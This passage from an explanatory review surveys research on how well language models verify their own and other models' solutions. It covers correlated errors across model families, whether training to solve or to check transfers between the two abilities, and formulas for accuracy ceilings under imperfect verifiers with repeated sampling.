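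*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found both patterns in a small group of models. It measured self-verification by the chance that a model rates a correct answer higher than a wrong one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this chance rose from about 0.77 for a 1.5B Qwen model to 0.89 for a 7B one. An 8B DeepSeek model trained on a reasoning model's solutions was not a strong self-verifier, though it was about as large as the 7B Qwen model.

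### Which tasks gain most

Verification helped most on GSM8K, AIME, 3SAT and Sudoku. It helped less on GPQA, both parts of MMLU, CSQA and matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether checking takes less knowledge or work than solving. For instance, a verifier can test a proposed 3SAT answer clause by clause without finding one itself.

Lu and colleagues argue that there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product. One does exist, which is to multiply both sides of the equation by a random vector and compare the results, but it helps only if the language model uses it. The theoretical difficulty of 3SAT matters little for problems this small. Eight variables allow only 256 combinations, and a random one satisfies all eight clauses about a third of the time.

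Verifiers judged solutions more accurately on tasks that generators solved more often. Gains from sibling and unrelated verifiers also tended to be higher on these tasks, but gains from self-verification were essentially unrelated to how often generators solved the task. AIME was an outlier. Lu and colleagues suggest that some models had been trained on similar problems, which is plausible because the competition's problems have been public for decades.

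### How much family matters for shared errors

If siblings make poor verifiers because they share the generator's mistakes, then errors should be more strongly correlated within families than across them. Four studies from 2026 measured this:

- Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared models on mathematics, science and general knowledge.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
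- *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images.
- Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity with two kinds of simple classifier, or probe.

The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide.

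| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions from MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The correlation is higher within families in every row, but it is substantial across families too. Liu also measured a correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from a single model. Switching to another model in the same family lowered this by 0.16, and switching to an unrelated model lowered it by another 0.05. By this measure, most of the benefit comes from using a different model, even one from the same family.

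Gorbett and colleagues worked out what a lower correlation is worth. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates a and b, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. The share that both accept is then 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. If the first model is the generator and the second its verifier, the verifier accepts 49% of the generator's errors at the higher correlation and 41% at the lower. If the generator is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions, accuracy after filtering is 88% at the higher correlation and 90% at the lower. Halving the verifier's rate of accepting false claims to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would help more than lowering the correlation, raising accuracy to 92%.

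The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was smaller still. With one probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With the other probe, same-family pairs did slightly better, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor predictor of whether a particular pair will work. The models judged fixed claims in this experiment, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

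Capability can matter more than family in how often two models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. A shared company added about 2 percentage points, while accuracy one standard deviation above average in both models added more than 13. On a second leaderboard, however, with 349 models, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while high accuracy in both models added 5.

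*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a 27B Qwen model and a Gemma model, which come from different families, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement in which claims the models got wrong, the Qwen and Gemma pair scored 0.78 and the two Qwen models scored 0.52. The Qwen and Gemma models were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

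If this pattern holds more widely, cross-family verification could become less useful as developers' best models converge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven families carried about as much information as two independent ones when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The panel's majority verdict was no better than that of the best single judge. Many of these items are ambiguous even to people, so some of the errors the judges shared may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority.

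### Evidence that a different model still helps

A second model can still be useful when correlations are high. Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing one. In self-scoring, a model rated its own solutions. In the panel method, Qwen3-235B and three unrelated models each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and their most common answer decided which candidate to submit.

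| Benchmark | Majority vote | Self-scoring | Panel | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (198) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

Self-scoring was no better than a majority vote, in line with Lu and colleagues' result for strong reasoning models. The panel's success is less direct evidence about verifiers, because its members solve problems instead of reading solutions. Some may also be better solvers than the generator. To control for this, Liu compared panels of distinct models with repeated samples from one model of the same accuracy. The distinct models still did better on AIME 2024, by 12.5 to 16.7 points, or four to five problems.

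Current frontier models also seem to make different mistakes when they check the work of AI agents against a list of requirements. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Whether that is low depends on how often the models err. If overlap means shared errors as a share of all errors made by either model, the errors of two independent verifiers would overlap by 18% if each were wrong 30% of the time, and by 5% if each were wrong 10% of the time.

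Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the practical choice most directly, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and writing by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 43% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another company's model found 57%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest model from the other companies, and a lightweight outside model did no better than self-review. The improvement may therefore come as much from using a more capable reviewer as from using a different one. Because the errors were planted, the experiment could not show whether a model overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally.

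## Whether training that improves solving also improves checking

Finished models differ in size, data and training method, so comparing them cannot show whether learning to solve problems also teaches a model to check solutions. Some researchers have instead measured both abilities during training. Models learn to recognize new facts before they can recall them. In mathematics and programming, training a model to check solutions usually makes it better at solving too, while training it to solve has had mixed effects on its checking.

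### An early comparison of answering, judging and critiquing

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked whether the gaps between three abilities shrink as models grow. The abilities were writing an answer, judging whether an answer has flaws, and writing a critique that names a flaw. They fine-tuned five pre-trained models of varying strength on all three tasks together, so that each model's critiques could draw on the same knowledge as its answers. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Four other tasks had answers that a program could check: adding six-digit numbers, 3SAT, sorting words alphabetically and answering reading-comprehension questions.

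To put the abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues had each model write two answers to a question and compared three quantities:

- the average quality of a single answer
- the quality of the answer that the model judged less likely to have flaws
- the quality of the answer that drew the milder critique, with people or a program deciding whether each critique was valid

Both answers address the same question, so a model gains nothing by recognizing which questions are hard. This avoids the pooling problem in the study by Lu and colleagues.

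Judging and critiquing both beat random choice, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, their advantage over random choice may have grown slightly with model size. Judging also beat critiquing there by about the same amount in all five models, so even the largest seemed to detect flaws that it did not put into words. Results on the other tasks were mixed, with judging ahead on 3SAT and critiquing ahead on addition and reading comprehension. As models grew, critiquing seemed to improve relative to judging on most of these other tasks, but the reverse happened on reading comprehension.

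Equally good judgment improves less on a random choice once a generator is usually right, so a steady advantage over a random choice would not mean that judgment stayed the same.

Larger models also got better at pointing out flaws in their own summaries, even though those flaws were harder to find. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to consider this trend fundamental, and they wondered whether it would hold under reinforcement learning, which they had not used. Their human reference was also imperfect. In a separate experiment with longer passages, people found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries without help and in 78% when they could see its critiques.

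The five models differed in their pre-training data as well as their strength. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) instead tested partially trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model family, on problems with planted mistakes. As pre-training continued within the same run, the models solved more of these problems and pointed out the mistakes more often. On one test of reasoning about programs, they seemed to learn to flag mistakes before they learned to correct them. Pre-training text contains examples of both solving and checking, so the experiment cannot show whether training on one improves the other.

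### Rewarding answers or rewarding verdicts

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained solving and checking separately, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters and about 17,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of each model to produce correct answers and another only to give correct verdicts on its own solutions, each for 1,000 steps.

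The training method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to a prompt, and each gets a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO computes a score for each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight responses are correct, those two score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, and the update makes the model more likely to write responses like the correct ones. If all eight rewards are the same, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

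For verdict training, Chen and colleagues collected fresh solutions from the current model at every step. They discarded malformed solutions and problems on which every attempt failed. They also kept equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so the model could not increase its reward by accepting or rejecting everything.

The table gives the average share of problems solved on six mathematics benchmarks, and the share of correct verdicts on solutions by a 7B DeepSeek model.

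| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, after answer training | Solving, after verdict training | Checking, before training | Checking, after answer training | Checking, after verdict training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not improve checking, although learning to check improves solving. Results for the two smaller models support the first claim, since answer training left the 1.5B model's checking almost unchanged and lowered the 3B model's by nearly 5 points. But answer training improved the 7B model's checking by 4.4 points, almost as much as verdict training did. Verdict training's advantage in checking shrinks from 16 points at 1.5B to 10.5 at 3B and less than 1 at 7B. Three sizes are too few to establish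 a trend, but the result for small models may not hold for large ones.

The evidence that verdict training improves solving is also weaker than the averages suggest, because the main comparison is with answer training, not with the untrained model. When Chen and colleagues took majority votes over 32 samples from the 1.5B model, it scored 52.2% on MATH500 before training, 54.2% after answer training and 55.2% after verdict training. By this measure neither kind of training helped much, although a majority vote can hide improvement in single attempts.

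The averages also hide differences between benchmarks. The 7B model scored higher on MATH500 after verdict training than after answer training (74.7% against 70.9%), but lower on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%). Its solutions were also shorter after verdict training, averaging 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained to check notices its own errors while solving. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked models to continue the solutions. Compared with the untrained model, the model trained to check recovered much more often, while the model trained to produce answers recovered only slightly more often.

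The transfer may have other causes. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves, so a reward for a correct verdict may partly be a reward for a correct solution. Verdicts can also provide a steadier training signal. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about two-thirds of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups because their rewards are identical. If its verdicts on a solution are right half the time, fewer than 1% of groups have identical rewards.

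If verifiers check by solving, answer training should also improve checking, but by less. A verifier that only compares answers gains about half a point of balanced accuracy for each point of solving accuracy, so a small improvement in solving would have little visible effect on checking. This could explain the flat result for the 1.5B model but not the 3B model's decline. Lu and colleagues likewise found that reasoning training could make models accept more of their own wrong solutions.

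A model can also learn to include checks in its solutions without getting better at catching errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) describes training models on Qwen3-8B's solutions to 6,000 mathematics problems. Some solutions corrected a wrong answer, and others only confirmed a right one. Raising the share of corrective solutions from 0% to 100% did not make the trained models more likely to correct a wrong answer. More reflection in the training data mainly improved the models' first answers.

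### Verification training as a warm-up

Developers can also train a model first to check and then to solve. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, tried this on competitive programming with ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. They gave the model about 160,000 candidate programs from earlier training runs and rewarded it for predicting whether each would pass its tests. The model could reason at length but could not run the programs.

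The true positive rate stayed at about 96%, while precision rose from about 78% to 89%. If the mix of correct and wrong programs stayed the same, the false positive rate must have fallen by more than half, because the odds that an accepted program was correct rose from about 3.5:1 to 8.1:1. The training therefore mainly taught the model to reject more wrong programs.

Zhang and colleagues then trained this model to write programs and tested it on 456 hard competition problems. Without the warm-up, accuracy leveled off at about 33% once the average answer reached 70,000 tokens. With the warm-up, the model reached about 38% at a similar length, solving roughly 23 more problems. In both runs, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of answer length, and the warm-up shifted the line upward. Zhang and colleagues call this a regularity of their setup, not a universal law.

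Although the answers were of equal length, the model given the warm-up received more training, because the warm-up came on top of all the usual answer training. The warm-up also exposed the new model to candidate programs from models that had already trained on solving. Some of the 5-point gain could therefore come from the extra training or from these examples.

Verification training alone raised accuracy on a single attempt from about 20% to 26%. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, barely changed, at 57% to 59%, so the model solved problems more reliably but could not solve many new ones. Subsequent answer training raised coverage to about 73%. A developer with a large sample budget would therefore gain little from verification training alone unless the model also chose among the samples.

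In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with a fixed number of training steps. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 113,000 mathematics problems, using either 250 steps of answer training or 145 steps of judging followed by 105 steps of answer training. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 74.0% to 76.1% with answer training alone and to 79.8% with judging first. The judge-first model also used an average of 14,800 tokens per solution instead of 23,400.

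Much of the difference in accuracy came from one competition, HMMT, where training on judging first raised the score from 60.8% to 70.0%. Without HMMT, the average advantage falls from 3.7 points to 2.3. On AIME 2024, a model trained only to judge scored 87.0%, about the same as the answer-trained model's 86.3%, and its solutions were no shorter. The shorter solutions appeared only after the switch to answer training.

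Chen and colleagues also tried a warm-up with a fixed total of 1,000 steps and got smaller gains. Compared with answer training alone, this warm-up added 1.4 points for the 1.5B model and 0.6 for the 3B model, and lowered the 7B model's score by 0.2. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked better and added 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points for the three models, respectively. Mixing both objectives within each step did not help the 3B model and lowered the 7B model's score by 1.7 points.

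Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that even advanced reasoning models often struggled to judge their own solutions, and that adding a self-verification phase to a newer system's training sped up learning and improved solving. Several of Chen's co-authors work at Meituan, so the two accounts are not fully independent. But the warm-up results from ByteDance and Xiaomi, where some of Duo's co-authors work, suggest the same.

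### Learning, forgetting and updating facts

Factual knowledge allows a cleaner test, because researchers can control what text a model is trained on. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the name of a medicine for a fictional disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They trained two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, ranging from 3B to 14B parameters. The training text contained only the paraphrases, so it included no examples of answering questions or checking claims about these facts.

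Models learned to recognize right answers before they could recall them. At some points in training, a model was well above chance at checking but almost never gave the right answer itself. This gap usually closed faster in larger models, and Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8B parameters, still had a gap at the end of training. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, with no sign of when the gap opened or closed.

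Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while checking declined more slowly and leveled off well above recall, especially in the larger models. In another experiment, they replaced the answer in every paraphrase with a new one. The models soon gave only the new answer, but they accepted both answers when checking.

These results might suggest that recall and recognition are separate abilities, but a single memory could produce all of them. Suppose training makes the true answer e^s times as likely as any given false one, where s is the strength of the memory. If checking means choosing between the true answer and one false one, and recall means choosing among 1,001 candidates, then

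checking = e^s / (e^s + 1),

recall = e^s / (e^s + 1,000).

| Strength of the memory, s | Checking | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 98% | 5% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 96% |

As s rises, checking improves long before recall does. If s later falls from 7 to 4, recall drops from 52% to 5%, while checking hardly changes. After an update, the new answer can be stronger than the old one while both remain much stronger than an unrelated false answer. This is only an illustration, since the real models judged one claim at a time and could be too willing to accept or reject. But it shows that a single ability can produce two different learning curves.

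In commercial models, the gap between checking and recalling facts depended on how much online coverage an event had. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor check facts about events with little coverage. With more coverage they could check but not recall, and with the most they could do both. They could do both for stock prices from earlier years than for basketball scores, but could not do both for lottery numbers from any year. Smaller versions of the commercial models had wider gaps, and more reasoning did not meaningfully improve recall or checking overall.

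The models also had trouble with facts that change over time. They were more likely to accept a wrong song for a Billboard chart position if the song had held that position a week earlier or later.

### A model of self-training driven by the gap

Song and colleagues found that the gain from checking nearly disappears within a few rounds of self-training. Sun and colleagues fitted an exponential decay to this process, which comes from a pair of equations, one for ordinary answers and one for filtered answers. U_s is the uncertainty of ordinary answers, measured as the average negative log-probability the model assigns to them. To produce a filtered answer, the model scores several of its own answers, drops those below a threshold and keeps the one with the lowest uncertainty per token. U_v is the uncertainty of these filtered answers. Lower values are better for both, and the gap between them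 is G = U_s − U_v.

The equations assume that this gap drives all improvement:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b),

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b).

Here α and β set how fast ordinary and filtered answers improve, with α larger than β, and k and b describe how strongly the gap drives training. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b),

which leads to the decay described earlier, with b/k as the part of the gap that never closes. If G₀ is the gap at the start, the total improvement in ordinary answers is

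α/(α − β) × (G₀ − b/k).

If filtered answers never improved (β = 0), ordinary answers would improve by the part of the gap that can close. If β were half of α, filtered answers would keep improving as ordinary answers caught up, and ordinary answers would improve by twice that amount. The limit of self-training therefore depends on how far ahead the filtered answers start and how fast they improve.

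The formula implies, implausibly, that if two models have the same constants and equally good filtered answers, the one with worse ordinary answers starts with a larger gap and, as long as β is above zero, finishes ahead. In practice the constants probably differ between models. When Sun and colleagues fitted the equations to three versions of a 1B model at different stages of training, α fell from 146 in the least trained version to 16 in the most trained. A developer would therefore need to run several rounds of self-training on a new model before estimating its limit.

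The equations fit Phi-4-mini's ten rounds closely, but their prediction about adding a stronger model's solutions is a better test. If these solutions replace some of the filtered answers, the final result should depend on how many are used and not on when they are added. Sun and colleagues added solutions from DeepSeek-V3 in the first round, evenly across rounds, or in the eighth round. Phi-4-mini's final accuracy differed by less than a point across the three schedules.

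The prediction held less well for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH. Accuracy was 49.2% with self-training alone, 51.3% with late outside help and 53.5% with early outside help, so delaying the help roughly halved its benefit. On GSM8K, outside help slightly lowered this model's accuracy on average. All these accuracies are for the training problems, so they do not measure how well the improvement carries over to new problems.

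The equations also cannot show whether checking improves with solving, because they assume that filtered and unfiltered answers improve in a fixed ratio. Filtered answers get better whenever the generator does, even if the verifier gets no better at checking.

### Predicting a verifier from a solving benchmark

A single growth curve may describe both recall and checking of simple facts, because the two could draw on the same memory but need different amounts of exposure. A single curve does not fit the reasoning experiments, where answer training made the 3B Qwen model worse at checking, while verdict training made it better at checking and left it at least as good at solving. Solving and checking overlap enough for training on one to affect the other, but their relative growth depends on what the training rewards.

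A solving benchmark is therefore a limited guide to how well a model checks solutions. After the two kinds of training, the 1.5B Qwen models were only 1.5 points apart in solving but 16 points apart in checking. The 3B models were 1 point apart in solving and 10.5 points apart in checking. Only the 7B models were close in both.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, asked a range of models to pick the better of two answers. On average, better solvers were better judges. When the prompt included the correct answer, all the models reached about 95% accuracy. Without it, they chose the wrong answer on 15% to 35% of the problems they could solve themselves, compared with 50% for random guessing. This seems to be because models solve problems less reliably while judging than when asked only to solve.

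Suppose two models each solve 80% of a benchmark's problems and judge answers to the rest at chance. If one misjudges answers to 15% of the problems it can solve and the other 35%, they will judge 78% and 62% of all answers correctly. The measured range covers models of different strengths, so the difference between equally good solvers is probably smaller.

The same study found that training can narrow the gap. When a 7B Qwen model was rewarded for both its verdict and the solution it wrote while judging, the failures on solvable problems fell by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when it was rewarded for the verdict alone. A forecaster can therefore use solving scores to rank verifiers that share a training recipe, but must test checking directly to compare verifiers trained with different recipes. The largest model in these controlled training experiments had 36B parameters, and frontier developers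 disclose little about how much of their training rewards verdicts.

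## What a fixed, imperfect verifier allows as samples are added

A developer who has measured how often a verifier errs on a particular generator's solutions can use simple probability to calculate how much additional samples can help. If the verifier accepts some wrong solutions, accuracy on a problem levels off below 100%, even though coverage keeps rising. The level depends on both the generator and the verifier, and may be hard to predict from results with a few samples.

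### The success formula

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for a simple procedure. A generator writes N solutions to one problem, and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The verifier has true positive rate t and false positive rate f. The system submits one of the accepted solutions at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

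For any one solution,

a = pt is the chance that it is correct and the verifier accepts it,

s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts it at all.

Choosing at random among the accepted solutions is equivalent to shuffling all N and submitting the first one that the verifier accepts. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any solution it accepts is correct with probability a/s, so

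success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s. This ceiling is the verifier's precision on the problem.

In the earlier example of 100 solutions, p was 0.4, t was 0.8 and f was 0.3, so a = 0.32, s = 0.5 and the ceiling is 64%. The table shows how success approaches the ceiling, and how the results change when either f or p is lower.

| Solutions drawn | Coverage, p = 0.4 | Success, p = 0.4 and f = 0.3 | Success, p = 0.4 and f = 0.15 | Success, p = 0.1 and f = 0.3 |
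|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 32% | 32% | 8% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% | 51% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 60% | 69% | 19% |
| 8 | 98% | 64% | 77% | 22% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 64% | 78% | 23% |

With four solutions, success is within 4 points of its ceiling and 27 points below coverage. With one solution, success is below the generator's own accuracy of 40%, because the verifier rejects a fifth of the correct solutions and the system has no other solution to submit. If the system submitted a rejected solution whenever the verifier accepted none, it would score 40% with one solution and have the same ceiling.

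Halving f makes no difference with one solution but adds 14 points in the long run. More generally, Iyengar proves that success is at most N(1 − p)f below what a verifier with f = 0 would achieve. So when f is small, a test with few samples cannot easily distinguish a good verifier from a perfect one.

Each additional solution multiplies the remaining distance to the ceiling by 1 − s. A stricter verifier accepts fewer solutions, so the success rate approaches its ceiling more slowly. Suppose a developer raises the acceptance threshold so that the verifier accepts only 40% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. With p = 0.4, the ceiling rises from 64% to 84%, but success with four solutions falls from 60% to 48%. The stricter setting is better only with seven or more solutions.

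Like the coverage formula, this one applies to one problem at a time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved each of 128 MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage with ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. Iyengar used the rates for individual problems and calculated 61%, which is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

Success on hard problems can also approach its ceiling slowly. If p and f are both 1% and t is 80%, the ceiling is 45%, and reaching nine-tenths of it takes about 130 solutions. A benchmark's average can therefore keep rising long after success on its typical problem has leveled off.

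### The ceiling in odds

Because the ceiling is the verifier's precision, the odds of a correct submission are again p/(1 − p) × t/f. For a ceiling of 99% at p = 0.4, t/f must be about 150, so a verifier that accepts 80% of correct solutions can accept only about 0.5% of wrong ones. This limit gets stricter as problems get harder for the generator, and at p = 0.1 it is below 0.1%.

A stronger generator raises p, but it can also raise f. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. To illustrate the possible effect on the verification gain, we can combine these two measured values of f with three assumptions: the weaker generator is right 40% of the time, the stronger one is right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions from both.

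| | Before filtering | Ceiling after filtering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker generator, f = 0.32 | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| Stronger generator, if f stayed at 0.32 | 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| Stronger generator, f = 0.83 | 80% | 81% | 1 point |

The gain falls by 24 points, about 13 because the stronger generator leaves less room for improvement and the other 11 because the verifier misses more of the stronger generator's errors. The stronger generator still gives better final accuracy, but drawing many solutions from it barely improves accuracy with this verifier.

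Iyengar found a similar rise in f for programs. The verifier was HumanEval's original tests, and programs counted as correct if they passed a larger set of tests. The original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Ranking the 17 generators by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by false positive rate.

Adjusting the threshold may prevent this for verifiers that give scores. Iyengar compared the 8B and 70B Llama-3.1 generators using 19 reward models, which are discriminative verifiers trained to score answers. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong solutions from the 70B generator than from the 8B one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct solutions passed, only 9 accepted more wrong solutions from the 70B generator. Apparently, both correct and wrong solutions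 from the 70B generator had received higher scores.

This result comes from one pair of generators on one benchmark, so strong generators' errors may still be harder to detect in other settings. The verifiers in the study by Zhou and colleagues gave verdicts with no adjustable threshold, and their true positive rates rose only slightly with stronger generators. In either case, a developer who changes the generator has to measure the verifier again.

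### When repeated checks help

A developer can try to improve t/f by checking each solution several times and taking the majority verdict. This works well if the checks err independently. The table uses the same verifier as before, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.3 for a single check.

| Checks per solution | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Ceiling at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 64% |
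| 3 | 90% | 22% | 73% |
| 9 | 98% | 10% | 87% |

The ceiling would approach 100% with enough independent checks, but further checks would not raise it if the verifier always repeated its first verdict.

Iyengar models the cases in between by giving each solution its own probability, q, that a check accepts it, with the checks independent given q. After many checks, a majority vote accepts nearly every solution with q above one half and rejects nearly every one with q below it. Repeating the check therefore corrects errors on solutions the verifier usually judges correctly, but makes errors nearly certain on solutions it usually misjudges.

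In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong solutions each pass 75% of checks, and the other 40% each pass 5%. A single check accepts 47% of wrong solutions, while a majority vote over many checks accepts 60%. Suppose also that the verifier always accepts 90% of correct solutions and always rejects the other 10%. Majority voting then leaves t at 90%, but at p = 0.4 it lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

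The ceiling can rise even when the false positive rate rises. If each correct solution instead passed 60% of checks, a majority vote over many checks would accept all of them, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53%. Repeated checks lower the ceiling only if they multiply f by a larger factor than t.

Iyengar tested this using solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and verdicts from eight language-model judges, with one judge chosen at random for each check. On MATH-500, going from one check to nine raised the acceptance of correct solutions from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong solutions from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger relative increase. A third of all wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so another check often repeated the error. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but its average hardly changed, and success stayed within 0.3 points of its earlier level.

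On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, nine checks cut the acceptance of wrong solutions by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 solutions, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The checks came from different models, so their errors were probably less correlated than if one model had checked each solution nine times. Repeating a single judge might therefore help less.

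Predicting the benefit requires error rates for individual problems. When Iyengar used the judges' average t and f for every GPQA question, the formula predicted gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, about twice the measured gains or more. The judges accepted both correct and wrong solutions more often on questions the generator solved more often, and average rates don't capture this pattern. Using per-question rates from a sample of other GPQA questions brought the predictions within 0.2 points of the measured gains.

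### Choosing how to spend a budget

The formula can also guide how a developer spends a fixed budget per problem. Iyengar's method, called SPLIT, works in three steps:

1. Collect a pilot sample, usually 32 solutions to each problem, with the verifier's verdicts and labels showing which solutions are correct.
2. Estimate how p, t and f vary between problems, and how far the errors of different generators and repeated checks coincide.
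3. Predict success for every affordable combination of generators, solutions, checks and acceptance thresholds, and choose the best.

Iyengar used half the problems in each benchmark for the pilot and the other half for testing. The table shows how many percentage points each choice fell below the best one in hindsight, averaged over budgets.

| Task and verifier | What the plan decides | SPLIT | Fixed rules |
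|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | Generators and number of solutions | 0.54 | Strongest generator: 12.35 |
| CodeContests, public tests | Generators and number of solutions | 0.62 | Strongest generator: 0.94 |
| MATH-500, language-model judges | Checks per solution | 0.06 | One check: 0.10; nine checks: 1.69 |
| GPQA, language-model judges | Checks per solution | 0.02 | One check: 2.58; nine checks: 3.84 |
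| SWE-bench Verified, language-model verifier | Acceptance threshold | 0.33 | Threshold of 0.5: 2.62; no verifier: 3.58 |

The large loss on MATH occurred because the smallest budgets did not allow even one solution from Llama-3-70B, so the rule of always using the strongest generator submitted nothing. SPLIT instead generated three solutions with the 8B model and solved 36% of the problems. At large budgets, the rule was close to the best choice. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the difference between SPLIT and this rule was not statistically significant.

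Checking each solution nine times gave poor results on GPQA, even though it made the verdicts more accurate. Each check used as much compute as writing a solution, so always running nine left little compute for writing solutions.

Results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for AI agents to fix, show the trade-off between strict and lenient verifiers. With one attempt per issue, filtering at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

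These results somewhat overstate SPLIT's performance, because the table reports the version Iyengar considers best suited to each setting. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that used the same true positive rate for all issues lost 2.36 points, nearly as much as the fixed threshold. A version that chose automatically between the two ways of modeling the verifier lost 0.56 points. All the solutions came from existing public collections, and most were produced by generators from 2024 or earlier, so the best choices for current models could be quite different.

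SPLIT also only needs to rank the options correctly. On MATH, its largest prediction error across the options averaged 11 points, but most of the error was common to all the options and did not affect the choice. SPLIT was less reliable at forecasting success with far more samples than the pilot contained.

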